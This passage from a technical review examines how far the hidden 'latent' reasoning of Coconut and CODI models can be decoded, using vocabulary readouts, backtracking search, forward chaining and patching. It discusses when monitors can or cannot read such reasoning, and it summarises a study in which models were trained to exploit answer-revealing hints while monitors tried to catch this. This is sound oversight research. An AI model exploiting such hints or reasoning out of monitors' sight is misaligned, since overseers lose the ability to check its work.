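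- 40 − 4 = 36
- 36 + 40 = 76
- 36 + 10 = 46
- 76 + 46 = 122

In Coconut's lists, 36 ranks first at position 1, 46 at position 4 and 122 at position 6, but the search doesn't find 76. The model seems to have added all three people's crabs at once, 36 + 46 + 40 = 122, and 40 does rank second at position 5. MultiChain doesn't include this three-step solution because its alternatives always have the same number of steps as the original, which has four.

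Another cause is numbers that the projection can't show cleanly, such as the 30% of watermelons, which appears as 30/100 in the gold trace. The third is a trace missing only one value, such as the 21 in Grayson's recycling problem. These causes can overlap, and either of the first two could explain the missing 21.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their success rates are a lower bound on how interpretable the models are. Their examples support this to some extent, but they give only one for each cause of failure and don't count how many failures each cause explains. All the examples come from Coconut on GPT-2, the model with the fewest failures. Nobody has shown that the same causes explain the third of cases that fail for CODI.

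Some features of the search also raise the rates. A number counts even if it ranks tenth, operators don't have to match, and matching the first part of a long number can count as matching the whole. If a few of the matches are accidental, the true rate could be lower than reported.

### Longer solutions

The success rate falls as solutions get longer, mainly beyond three steps. Under the lenient version, Coconut's rate on GPT-2 drops from 99% for two-step solutions to 38% for five-step ones, and CODI's drops from 85% to 20%.

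The rate falls partly because a five-step solution has four intermediate results that could be missed, while a two-step solution has only one. But individual results are also harder to find in longer problems. If each result appears independently of the others, a rate of 38% for four results means that each appears about 79% of the time, compared with 99% for the single result in a two-step solution. For CODI, the figure drops from 85% to about 67%.

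Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity to maintain long solutions. The training and layout of the latents are consistent with that explanation. Coconut's curriculum on GPT-2 provides latents for only three equations. In the printed examples from CODI on GPT-2, numbers rank first mainly at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. A solution with four intermediate results would need a different number at each of those positions, but Walt's and Terry's lists both repeat a value.

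Merged steps could produce the same pattern. Longer solutions offer more ways to combine two steps into one, and the search doesn't include the shortened versions. A model that merged steps, for example by solving five-step problems in four, would score lower as solutions got longer, even if its vectors were no harder to read. The reported results can't distinguish between the two explanations. The models also solve few long problems, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe leave out solutions of more than five steps because fewer than three were available.

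The two studies of CODI can be compared on problems with a single intermediate result. The match rate for these is 97.1% in Shen and colleagues' table and 85% in the backtracking search, even though the search reads ten tokens per position instead of five. One likely reason is that the search must also find every operand. A solution may use the 7 days in a week or the 100 in a percentage, and if that number is in neither the question nor the lists, the trace fails even when the intermediate result appears in the lists.

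### What the percentages are percentages of

All the high figures so far exclude problems the model got wrong. Ouali and colleagues instead counted all 1,319 test questions. They read only the top token at each position and required every intermediate result to appear in order. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI passed on 38.5% of questions and Coconut on 19.1%, compared with 3.8% for a model trained without reasoning and read at six pause tokens.

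They used the Coconut model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe had trained, so at least for that model, the difference between 19.1% and a figure of 65% to 71% comes from how the numbers were counted. The table compares the main figures.

| Study | Model | Problems counted | Tokens read per position | What must appear | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | CODI | Correct answers | 5 | Intermediate results | 97.1%, 83.9% and 75.0% for one, two and three results |
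| Dilgren and Wiegreffe, strict | Coconut, GPT-2 | Correct answers | 10 | Results and all operands | 65% |
| | Other three | Correct answers | 10 | Results and all operands | 8–17% |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe, lenient | Coconut, GPT-2 | Correct answers | 10 | Results, and operands not in the question | 93% |
| | Other three | Correct answers | 10 | Results, and operands not in the question | 65–71% |
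| | All four | Wrong answers | 10 | The same, with the correct answer in the top ten | 24–36% |
| Ouali and colleagues | CODI, Llama | All questions | 1 | Intermediate results in order | 38.5% |
| | Coconut, Llama | All questions | 1 | Intermediate results in order | 19.1% |

The choice of problems alone can account for much of the gap. In Ouali and colleagues' runs, CODI answered 55.6% of the questions correctly. If all its passes on their test were on those questions, its pass rate among them would be 69%, close to the rate from the lenient search. For Coconut, which answered 36.0% correctly, the same calculation gives 53%. Both figures are upper limits, because some passes were probably on questions the models answered incorrectly.

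Measuring readability over all problems instead of only the correctly answered ones can change which model looks more readable. Coconut on GPT-2 got 401 of the 1,194 problems right, and 93% of those had a readable solution, which is about 373 problems, or 31% of the whole set. CODI on Llama had a readable solution for only 65% to 71% of its correct answers, but it got 683 problems right. It therefore had both a correct answer and a readable solution on 444 to 485 problems, or 37% to 41% of the set.

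Researchers studying how a model reaches correct answers can reasonably set the wrong ones aside, but someone overseeing a model in use doesn't know which answers are correct and needs a rate for all of them. For Coconut on GPT-2, adding the successes on wrong answers brings the total to somewhere between 47% and 55% of all problems. Measuring this rate requires a gold trace to search for. An overseer without one has to recover the steps from the lists themselves, which a method called forward chaining attempts to do.

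#### Solutions and steps

A success rate for whole solutions can understate how much information the latents contain. Grayson's solution has three intermediate results (6, 15 and 21), and the search found two of them. It also found two of the three in Rani's solution (36, 76 and 46). The readout therefore scored zero out of two on whole solutions, even though it found four of the six intermediate results.

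The same reasoning applies to CODI's 20% on five-step solutions, which is compatible with two-thirds of the individual results being readable. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, as well as Ouali and colleagues, report rates only for whole solutions, and Shen and colleagues' table could show rates for either whole solutions or individual steps. The share of individual steps that can be read across a full test set is therefore not known with any confidence, although the same lists would be enough to calculate it.

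### What the other latents decode to

None of these studies reports what share of latents decode to something meaningful. The 93% success rate is for solutions, and a solution can be complete while many of the latents contribute nothing to it. The printed examples suggest that the share of readable latents is a good deal lower than 93%, at least for the top token.

In the problem about Carmen's puzzles, the top token is a number at three of the seven positions, the hash signs that introduce the answer at another three, and the end-of-text marker at one. The pattern is the same in the problem about Rani's crabs. Coconut's lists also include, at lower ranks, the begin- and end-of-thought markers and words with no obvious link to the problem, such as "whereas", "because", "David" and "Brain".

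CODI's lists have different filler. In Walt's problem, the top five tokens at position 1 are all punctuation, mostly exclamation marks, colons and full stops. Position 3 is similar, and position 5 has the closing brackets of an equation followed by more punctuation. Stray words also appear in the lists that contain numbers. At position 2, "self" ranks third, behind two versions of 28 and ahead of 32 and 24. The lists for Terry's problem include "selection" and "Sport".

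In CODI on GPT-2, the numbers and the filler tend to alternate, as *Scratchpad Thinking* describes. Dilgren and Wiegreffe see the same pattern in their CODI-GPT-2 example, but not in Coconut. CODI on Llama also seems to have some latents that hold results and some that don't, but they don't clearly alternate. In one Llama example, position 0 has no whole number in the top ten tokens.

Measuring the share of meaningful latents requires a definition of "meaningful." Three of Carmen's seven latents have a number from the solution as their top token, but six have one among their top three tokens. The additional numbers rank just below the marker: 3 and 10 at position 0, 5 and 8 at position 3, and 30 at position 5. Only position 2 has no number from the solution in its top three.

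The markers are hard to classify as meaningful or meaningless. During training, the text that follows Coconut's latents is either the next equation or the hash signs and the answer. A latent that ranks the hash signs first therefore sensibly predicts what the model would write if it had to stop thinking and produce text, but a reader can't learn anything about the arithmetic from it. The closing brackets in CODI's lists are similar, since they naturally follow the result of an equation.

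Nor do all the readable latents add something new. Of the four numbers that rank first in Walt's lists, three are 28.

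## Recovering the steps without an answer key

The backtracking search can only look for solutions that someone has already written down. This makes it less useful for explaining wrong answers, because a model that goes wrong has often done something that isn't in the gold trace. A failed search shows only that the model didn't visibly follow a known solution. A successful search can also be misleading. In the problem about Bailey's allowance, the search found the gold trace even though the model's answer was wrong.

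A monitor checking a model in everyday use has no gold trace, since having one would mean the answer was already known. An early workshop version of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study had only the backtracking search and called for methods that don't rely on an expected trace. The later version adds such a method, forward chaining, which builds possible steps from the decoded numbers and tests them by editing the question.

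### How forward chaining works

1. Go through the latent positions in order, then the answer position. At each one, take the highest-ranked whole number in the top ten as the result of a step, ignoring any words or punctuation above it. If there is no whole number, move on.
2. Collect the numbers that could have produced this result. These are the numbers in the question, the results at earlier positions, and every whole number in the top ten at one earlier position. For Coconut that is the position just before, and for CODI it is two before, presumably because CODI's results tend to be two positions apart.
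3. List every way of combining two or three of these numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division that gives the result.
4. Test each candidate step. Change a number in the question that the step depends on, work out what the result should become, and run the model on the edited question. The check passes if the highest-ranked whole number at the same position is the predicted one. Each candidate gets three checks, and the experimenter decides how many must pass.
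5. Find the earliest step that produces the model's final answer and work backwards, adding the steps that produced its operands. The trace counts as verified only if every step in it does.

The method has to try every operation because the lists rarely contain operators, but this produces many expressions that give the right result by coincidence. Eight available numbers give 168 different two-number expressions and more than 5,000 ways to write a three-number one. A correct result is therefore weak evidence for a candidate, and the method relies on the checks to rule out false ones.

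The checks assume that the model does the same step at the same position after the edit. An earlier experiment on a Llama-based CODI model partly supports this, since the intermediate results of three-step problems appeared at the same two positions each time.

### The medals problem

Dilgren and Wiegreffe illustrate the method with a problem that CODI on Llama-3.2-1B answers correctly. Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals. The task is to find the total number of medals, which is 390.

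Position 0 has no whole number in its top ten. At position 1 the highest-ranked whole number is 39, but the search finds no combination of 22, 5 and 10 that gives 39. It evidently doesn't use the same number twice, since 22 + 22 − 5 would work. At position 2 the highest-ranked whole number is 17, which has two candidate explanations, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. The longer one makes no sense as a way to solve the problem, but the search can't rule it out using only the numbers. The table shows what each candidate predicts when the question changes.

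| Edit to the question | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | 22 − 5 predicts | Decoded at position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 22 becomes 21 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

Only changes to the 5 or the 10 can separate the candidates, because changing the 22 moves both predictions by the same amount. The three checks on 5 + 22 − 10 each changed a different number, and it passed only one. The three checks on 22 − 5 changed the 22 twice and the 5 once, and it passed all of them.

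The method then verifies 22 + 17 = 39 at position 4, with three passes out of three, and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer position, with two out of three. Working back from 390 gives the whole solution (22 − 5 = 17, 22 + 17 = 39, 39 × 10 = 390), which matches the gold trace. The solution counts as verified if the threshold is one or two passes per step, but not if it is three.

If the method requires only one pass, 5 + 22 − 10 would also qualify. The method then picks the correct step only because it tries shorter expressions first when the operands come from the same source. Results that require one pass are therefore weaker evidence of which calculation the model performed than results that require two or three.

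The order of the steps is also uncertain. The 39 is already at position 1, before the 17 appears, and in three of the four edited questions, position 1 also has the correct new total for Ali and Izzy. The model may have computed the total directly from the question, for example as 22 + 22 − 5, without computing the 17 first. The recovered trace is a valid solution whose numbers change when the question is edited, but its steps may not be in the order the model computed them.

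### How often it finds a trace

For Coconut on GPT-2, forward chaining found a verified trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one check, 84% with two checks, and 67% with all three. The lenient backtracking search also scored 93% for this model, but the match is a coincidence because the two methods used different sets of problems and different tests.

CODI's results depend little on the base model. Switching from GPT-2 to Llama changes the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and in both versions the intermediate result tends to be the highest-ranked whole number at its position. The same switch lowers Coconut's rate by up to 49 points. Where the drop is that large, forward chaining verifies a trace for at most 44% of correct answers.

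Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret this as Coconut's reasoning being much less readable from its latents on Llama than on GPT-2. The backtracking search found traces for roughly two-thirds of the Llama model's correct answers, but it accepted a number anywhere in the top ten, while forward chaining requires each result to outrank every other whole number. The latents may also contribute little to many of the Llama model's correct answers, which would leave fewer steps to find. A version that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained to answer with or without latents solved 30.1% of the arithmetic problems with them and 29.2% without.

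### Why wrong answers yield fewer traces

For Coconut on GPT-2, the rate is up to 62 points lower on wrong answers than on correct ones. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps when it answers incorrectly, and that skipping them makes a miscalculation more likely.

That may be true, but the method would find fewer traces for wrong answers even if the model skipped no steps. It accepts only exact arithmetic, so a slip in the last step breaks the trace. When Ali's 22 medals are changed to 21, CODI's lists contain the correct values 16 at position 2 and 37 at position 4, but the model answers 367 instead of 370. Forward chaining would reject the last step because 37 × 10 isn't 367, though a human reader would recognise it.

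Edits can also cause new mistakes. When Izzy has 6 fewer medals instead of 5, position 2 correctly changes to 16, but position 4 has 40 when it should have 38, and the model answers 400. This edit would have counted against the step 22 + 17 = 39, so the three checks the step passed must have used other edits. A model probably makes more such mistakes on problems it already gets wrong. If so, more of its steps will fail the checks, even when it is following the same procedure as before.

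The method should do better when the arithmetic is right and the reasoning is wrong. In Bailey's problem, the lists contain 40 at position 1 and 140 at position 4, which fits 5 × 8 = 40 followed by 100 + 40 = 140. If those steps passed the checks, a reader could see exactly where the model went wrong. (Bailey's question mentions the 8 weeks twice, which would probably exclude it from the test.)

### Which problems qualify

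Forward chaining runs only on the 460 problems whose numbers are all different single tokens, because with a repeated number it would be unclear which one to change. Each step must also depend on at least one number in the question. A step that multiplies 7 days by 24 hours would fail this requirement if the question mentioned neither number, because there would be nothing to change. Logic puzzles are a poor fit because many of their steps may have the same result, such as "true".

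The 460 problems were selected using the gold traces. Without those traces, a monitor can check whether the numbers in a question repeat, but it can't check in advance whether an intermediate result will repeat one of them or need two tokens. It would therefore run forward chaining on some unsuitable problems, and the success rates on the 460 problems don't show how often it would fail on the unsuitable ones.

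Checking is also slower than latent reasoning. Even if the first candidate is always right, a three-step solution needs nine extra runs of the model. That is acceptable for research or spot checks, but checking every question would cancel the speed advantage of reasoning in six vectors.

### Following the question and producing the answer

A verified step shows that a decoded number changes with the question as a particular calculation predicts. This is much stronger evidence than finding the number once, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on the number, because an edit to the question can affect every later position. The model could compute 22 − 5 at position 2 and still get 390 without using the result.

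The edited medals questions provide weak evidence that the answer depends on the decoded total. When position 4 wrongly decodes to 40, the model answers 400, ten times the wrong number. But both errors could come from the same earlier mistake. Separating these explanations requires changing the latent without changing the question, as patching does.

A failed check is ambiguous too, because a model can answer correctly without being able to follow an edit. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) edited ProsQA puzzles so that the other category became the correct answer. They tested a GPT-2 Coconut model during training as latents replaced more of its written steps. Over two stages of training, its accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, while the share of correct answers that changed with the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. These figures are for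 final answers to logic puzzles and don't carry over to decoded arithmetic, but they show that the assumption behind the checks can fail in a model that scores well.

### A missing trace as a warning

Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose that readability could signal whether an answer is correct. The size of the gap makes this plausible for Coconut on GPT-2, but how useful it would be depends on how often the model is right.

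Suppose the model answers one-third of the problems correctly, close to its rate on the full test set, and suppose the 62-point gap occurs at each setting in turn. (The gap is the largest that Dilgren and Wiegreffe report, so it need not apply to all three.)

| Passes required | Trace found, correct answers | Trace found, wrong answers | Chance that an answer with a trace is correct | Chance that an answer without one is wrong |
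|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 93% | 31% | 60% | 95% |
| Two of three | 84% | 22% | 66% | 91% |
| Three of three | 67% | 5% | 87% | 85% |

Without any signal, an answer would be wrong 67% of the time, so a missing trace would be informative at every setting. A trace that passes only one check per step would provide little reassurance.

The warning would be less useful for a more accurate model. If 90% of answers were correct and the rates in the middle row still held, only 35% of the answers without a trace would be wrong, so most warnings would be false alarms.

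Some of the signal may not come from reading latents. The last step of each trace produces the final answer, so checking that step means checking whether the model's answer changes correctly when the question does. A model that handles several versions of a problem consistently probably got the original right. One could test whether this explains the signal by editing the questions and looking only at the answers. If that predicted correctness equally well, the decoded steps would still help explain an answer, but they would not help predict whether it is wrong.

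Forward chaining can also be compared with detectors trained on hidden vectors. Researchers usually score these by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Forward chaining's best gap, 62 points, gives an AUROC of 0.81 when treated as a yes-or-no signal. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.95 for a simple classifier that predicts from hidden vectors whether written reasoning is correct, and 0.82 for self-consistency, which measures how well repeated attempts agree. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but forward chaining at its best looks closer to self-consistency than to the trained classifier.

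*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) applies the same approach to latents. It trains a classifier to predict whether the answer is correct from a sequence of up to 32 latents, and the predictions improve when the classifier receives more of the sequence. Unlike forward chaining, which needs no training, such classifiers need many answers already marked right or wrong. They also return only a probability, without the steps that a person could check in a recovered trace.

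A monitor may also need to detect when a model got its answer from a source other than its reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, fine-tuned models to exploit hints that revealed the answer, then tested whether monitors could detect when a hint had changed the model's response. In written arithmetic, the answer contradicted the last computed step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of cases where it didn't. A similar mismatch in the latents could leave forward chaining without a step that leads to the answer.

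Ferreira and colleagues trained a language model to classify the raw vocabulary readout of CODI on Llama together with its answer, without reconstructing steps from the latents. On GSM8k, this monitor had an AUROC of about 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one given only the answer. On SVAMP, a different set of arithmetic problems, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.81, so most of the benefit disappeared.

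## Where intermediate values sit in controlled arithmetic, and whether the model uses them

Patching replaces one vector without changing the question, so unlike forward chaining, it can test whether the answer depends on a decoded number. It works best on templated problems, where the experimenter knows every intermediate value and can prepare a vector for any value they want to insert.

### Two values in two places

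Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe a December 2025 experiment on a Llama-based CODI model. The experiment used 20 word-problem templates, each with three blanks for numbers from 1 to 10 and each taking three steps to solve. In one template, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, then each current member recruits 2 people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. The researchers filled the blanks in different ways to make 1,000 prompts.

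On the team problem, vocabulary projection shows 8 at position 2 and 16 at position 4. Most of the tokens at the other positions have very low probability and no obvious meaning. Across the whole set, the first intermediate value had a high probability at position 2 and the second at position 4. The medals problem shows the same pattern, with its first two results, 17 and 39, at positions 2 and 4, although this was in a CODI model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained separately.

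This is stronger evidence than a search through seven lists of ten tokens. The researchers knew which value to look for and found it in the same place each time, so chance matches are much less of a concern. But all the problems have the same number of steps, which may make a fixed place for each result easier to learn, or at least easier to see.

The final answer doesn't appear at any latent position, as CODI's shortened training traces would lead one to expect.

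The model got only about 55% of the template problems right, and the two intermediate values also had a high probability on the problems it got wrong. If 8 and 16 both have a high probability and the answer is still not 24, the mistake probably happened in the last step, after the latents. Forward chaining found far fewer traces for wrong answers, but it also requires the last step to be exact, so the two findings are compatible. Correct intermediate values are therefore not a sign that the answer is correct.

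### Replacing one vector at a time

To test whether the model needs these values, the researchers overwrote the latent at one position with one of three replacements:

- an average of the latents from other prompts with the same intermediate values
- an average from prompts with different intermediate values
- a random vector.

Averaging vectors across prompts keeps what they share and blurs differences such as wording. If the vector at position 4 matters only because it holds 16, replacing it with an average over other problems with the same values should work just as well.

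Same-value averages left accuracy unchanged. Different-value averages lowered it notably at positions 2 and 4 but had no effect at positions 0, 1 and 3. Accuracy therefore doesn't seem to depend on problem-specific information in the vectors the model feeds back at those three positions. The researchers suggest that these vectors may do some general mathematical work.

Even random vectors did no harm at the last two positions. The result for position 6 is not very informative, because CODI never feeds that vector back in. But the result for position 5 suggests that the model needs nothing more from the latents once it has taken in the second intermediate value.

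Experiments that cut the latents short by inserting the end-of-thought marker early support the same conclusion. Accuracy rose sharply with the fifth latent, and the sixth added nothing. The fifth vector fed back to the model comes from position 4, so accuracy jumps just when the model receives the second intermediate value as an input.

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model was using the number in its arithmetic, because putting the wrong vector into a network can also disrupt it. The researchers therefore checked whether a patch at position 4 changed the answer in a predictable way. If the new vector stands for 20 instead of 16, a model that adds the value at that position to 8 should now answer 28.

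They tried this with averages from the same template, with averages from different templates, and with a version that also replaced the internal states of every layer at that position. All three produced the predicted answer far more often than a random vector did. Without patching, the model almost never gave that answer. The success of vectors from other templates is evidence that the latent carries the value in a form that doesn't depend on the story around it.

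However, the flips were not very frequent. The question still implied the original answer, and the model had other ways to reach it. For instance, it could compute 24 as 8 × 3 without using the 16. Signs of the intermediate values, and even the final answer, also appeared in the model's activations on the question itself, before any latent, so a patched latent has to compete with what the model has already computed. The flips show only that the model uses the value at position 4 on some problems.

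### Hiding the numbers in the question

Another experiment removed this competition. For each template, the researchers made 50 versions with different numbers and averaged the model's activations on the question across them. The averaged question keeps the problem's structure but blurs the numbers, and the model almost never answers it correctly.

They then put latents back in. Latents from the original problem raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Averaged latents from other prompts with the same intermediate values did equally well, while latents with different values did not restore any accuracy.

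It matters more that the scores are equal than how high they are, because the averaged latents contain little about the original problem apart from its two intermediate values. If the original latents had held something else that the model needed, they should have scored higher than the averaged ones. This test therefore suggests that the intermediate values are the useful content.

The size of the recovery is harder to interpret. The latents were enough to solve roughly a third of the problems that the model would normally get right. The others may depend on the question as well as the latents. For example, a template whose last step needs a number from the question can't be solved from two intermediate values alone. Averaging also puts the model in a state that didn't occur in training, which could lower the score for reasons unrelated to the latents.

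Relying on a latent also doesn't mean gaining much from it. The same researchers trained one model to answer directly, with written reasoning, or with latents, so all three modes shared the same training. Latents raised accuracy from 36.7% to 41.6% on GSM8k, and from 67.8% to 83.3% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained their own model with the same method and got the opposite result on GSM8k, where accuracy was 33.7% with latents and 36.1% without. A model may use a number in a latent when it is there and still do about as well from the question alone.

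### A task with one intermediate value at a time

Word problems allow shortcuts, so Liang and Pan used a task called polynomial iteration, in which each value depends on the one before it. The model receives a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The first state is the first number, and each later state follows from the rule

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50),

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. Take the inputs 6, 12 and 4. The first state is 6. The second is 6 × 12 + 1 = 73, which leaves 23. The third is 23 × 4 + 1 = 93, which leaves 43, and this is the answer. Liang and Pan call this a two-hop problem because it applies the rule twice. The only value to compute along the way is 23.

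Their model is far smaller than the Llama model, with three layers of two attention heads each, and they trained it only on this task. It has the usual six latents, numbered like CODI's z labels.

On two-hop problems, the intermediate state is readable at every position from 1 to 6. Its probability, averaged over all layers and test problems, ranges from 0.36 to 0.71, compared with 0.02 for a random guess among 50 values.

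Two further experiments show where the model uses the state. In the first, Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the begin marker, the latents and the end marker. On problems the model normally gets right, accuracy fell from 100% to 3.8%. They then unblocked one position at a time to see whether each was enough on its own.

In the second, they took pairs of problems with the same last input but different intermediate states, and copied the model's internal state at one position from one problem into the other. If the model uses the state at that position, its answer should change to that of the problem the state was copied from.

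| Position | Accuracy when the answer can attend only here (%) | Answers that change to the other problem's answer after a swap here (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (begin marker) | 4.9 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 87 | 80.1 |
| 2 | 97 | 71.5 |
| 3 | 94 | not reported |
| 4 | 80 | not reported |
| 5 | 47 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 28 | 0 |
| End marker | 4 | 0 |

The columns differ at position 0, where a swap nearly always changes the answer although attending to it is almost useless. The model feeds what it computes at position 0 back in as the next input, so a swap there alters every later latent. The answer position then gets the altered state from positions 1 to 4.

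Positions 5 and 6 show the opposite pattern. The intermediate state is readable there, and the answer position can sometimes recover it when it has no other source. But swapping it there makes almost no difference, so the model barely uses these late copies. It can read the state from earlier positions instead.

This redundancy complicates any patching experiment that changes one position at a time. If a swap has no effect, the position may hold nothing, or another position may hold the same thing. The redundancy may also partly explain why the answer rarely flipped in the team problem.

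### The last input takes another route

The latents in the polynomial task don't contain everything the model needs for the last step. In the worked example, the model needs both 23 and the last input, 4. The 23 is in the latents, but Liang and Pan couldn't recover the 4 from them, even with a trained classifier. Instead, several attention heads at the answer position attend directly to the last input.

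Liang and Pan confirmed this by patching. They doubled one input (mod 50), which made the model answer incorrectly, and then restored internal states from the original run. When the last input was the one changed, restoring the state at any latent position recovered none of the lost accuracy, while restoring it at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of it.

With the second input corrupted, the result was nearly the reverse. Restoring the begin marker's state after the second layer recovered 100%, restoring position 1 recovered about 80%, and restoring position 2 about 70%. Restoring later latents recovered nothing.

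So the latents compute 23, the question supplies the 4, and the model combines them only at the answer position. CODI's latents on school arithmetic may work similarly. If so, it was correct to accept operands from the question in the lenient search.

### What disappears on longer chains

A three-hop problem has two intermediate states. In most of Liang and Pan's training runs, both are readable, the first from early in the latents and the second mainly at the end-of-thought marker. In some runs, only the second is readable. Decoding only the six latents, without the end marker, could therefore miss a state that the model had computed. The appendix text and a figure caption label the states differently; this description follows the caption, which fits the patching results.

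On problems with four or more hops, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, can be read reliably. On a seven-hop problem, for example, the sixth state appears in the earlier latents and the seventh in the later ones, while the eighth is the answer. The states before the sixth are not readable. The same pattern appeared at 31 hops.

A shortage of latents doesn't explain this. Liang and Pan varied the number of latents from 1 to 20 on the 31-hop task, and also tried models with two to seven layers, but the visible chain didn't get longer.

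They attribute the loss largely to the task itself, because arithmetic mod 50 often destroys information. For example, if the next input is 10, a state of 23 becomes 231 and a state of 28 becomes 281, and both reduce to 31 mod 50. After that step, whether the earlier state was 23 or 28 no longer affects the answer. With inputs drawn evenly from 1 to 49, about 59% of steps merge states in this way. The answer therefore depends mostly on the last few steps, and the model can often do without an exact record of the earlier ones.

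A prime modulus such as 41 never merges states, so the model would have to track the whole history, and it mostly fails. The table shows accuracy on problems of up to 31 hops for three models of the same size.

| Modulus | Written reasoning | CODI | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 48 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 49 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |

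The moduli 48 and 49 make a good comparison because they are almost the same size. About two-thirds of steps merge states with modulus 48, compared with only one in eight with modulus 49. CODI's accuracy is more than 70 points lower with 49.

On long chains with modulus 41, even the last intermediate state becomes unreadable. The model also usually gets the answer wrong on these chains, so it seems not to have formed the state at all.

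To check that the cause was merging and not some peculiarity of prime numbers, Liang and Pan replaced the multiplication with fixed lookup tables that map each of 50 states to a new state. This let them choose how many tables merged states. On five-hop problems, all the intermediate states were readable when every table merged states, only the late ones were readable when some tables did, and none were readable when no table did. On shorter chains of two to four hops, the states were readable even without merging. The number of steps a reader can recover therefore depends on both the length of the chain and how much of its history the model has to keep.

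School arithmetic rarely merges values like this, and a GPT-2 or Llama model has much more capacity than a three-layer model, so these limits don't carry over directly. But they suggest another possible reason why whole solutions become harder to find in longer word problems, which is that the model may never form some of the values. If so, a better readout wouldn't find them.

Liang and Pan also tested which part of CODI's training makes the late states readable. Removing the alignment loss made little difference on the 31-hop task, but when they also removed the teacher's loss, the late states no longer appeared reliably. This supports the suspicion that latents are readable because the same network also learns to write out the steps, at least in this small model.

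### Do the latents take turns storing and computing?

*Scratchpad Thinking* attributes the alternation of readable and unreadable latents in CODI on GPT-2 to even-numbered steps storing information and odd-numbered steps computing.

Two kinds of intervention support the claim. Disturbing the features that represent numbers does the most damage at the storing steps. When the model is forced to answer early, accuracy jumps after the computing steps. Both findings agree with the template experiment on Llama when steps are numbered by CODI's z labels. In that experiment, the sensitive vectors were at positions 2 and 4, and accuracy jumped at the fifth latent.

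The forum post *neverix's Shortform* (2026) repeated CODI's readout on GPT-2 and added maps of what each position attends to, averaged over all layers and heads. Positions 0, 2 and 4 decoded to readable results and usually attended to the operands of a calculation. Positions 1, 3 and 5 decoded to apparently random characters, and each attended most to the position just before it. Later calculations that needed an earlier result attended to these unreadable positions rather than the readable ones.

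neverix concludes from this that positions 0, 2 and 4 compute while 1, 3 and 5 store. Going by the z labels, *Scratchpad Thinking* assigns the opposite roles. neverix treats the two findings as the same, which would be right if *Scratchpad Thinking* counted its steps from one.

Whatever the numbering, both descriptions can be partly right, because a latent is the output of one position and the input of the next. In the team problem, the vector that reads as 8 is produced at position 2 and fed in at position 3, where the model processes it into internal states that later positions can attend to. The 8 is therefore readable at position 2 and available for later use at position 3, and either could reasonably be called the place where the model stores it.

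This would also explain why replacing the vector from position 3 did no harm in the template experiment. That vector is the output of position 3, and the 8 was in the input. An unreadable latent in the lists may therefore come from a position that does something important, even if the vector itself contains nothing the model needs.

neverix also noticed that once the model has finished its intermediate steps, the top number stops changing. It settles on a value that is one operation away from the answer. This accounts for the repeated entries in the earlier examples. Walt's lists stay at 28, and the answer is 41 − 28 = 13. Terry's stay at 15, and the answer is 5 × 15 = 75.

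#### Where the pattern breaks down

The alternation doesn't hold for latent reasoning models in general, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't find it in Coconut. Three printed examples suggest that Coconut on GPT-2 has its own regular layout, with readable operands one position before the result, though they are too few to establish a rule. In the problems about Carmen's puzzles and Rani's crabs, operands appear at positions 0, 3 and 5, and the results follow at 1, 4 and 6. Bailey's problem follows the same layout as far as position 4.

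CODI on Llama is less regular than CODI on GPT-2. In the medals problem, for example, 39 appears at position 1 as well as position 4. The first result also appears later than in the GPT-2 examples, where it is at position 0.

Liang and Pan's small model doesn't alternate on two-hop problems either. The single intermediate state stays readable at all six positions after the marker. Switching between tasks may be unnecessary because the model has six latents and only one value to store.

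The other forum evidence mostly concerns differences between even and odd positions. *Latent Reasoning Sprint #1*, a 2026 post, used the trained model from the template experiment, so it is not an independent replication. The numbers it searched for appeared most often at positions 2 and 4. Excluding position 1, probabilities were most spread out at positions 3 and 5. The post interprets this pattern as storage at the even positions and active computation at the odd ones.

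Part of the post's argument depends on a counting error. In the patching experiment, which counted from one, patching the third and fifth latents lowered accuracy. The post counts from zero but treats these as its own latents 3 and 5, and suggests that their wide spread explains the drop. In the post's numbering, the sensitive latents are at positions 2 and 4, where numbers are easiest to read. The post also gives the answer to the team problem as 10 instead of 24, so its claim that a fitted lens recovers the final answer to that problem is about the wrong number.

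*Latent Reasoning Sprint #4*, from the same series, looked for the directions along which CODI's hidden vectors vary most. When plotted along the first two, vectors from even and odd steps form separate groups. The keys and values, the stored states that later positions attend to, showed no such grouping under the same analysis. The grouping of the hidden vectors doesn't show how the model uses them, because readable and unreadable vectors would differ regardless.

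The pattern also may not come from how CODI trains latents. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports a similar alternation in control models, including one trained on written reasoning with no latent training.

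## Which entities can be read in logic and graph problems

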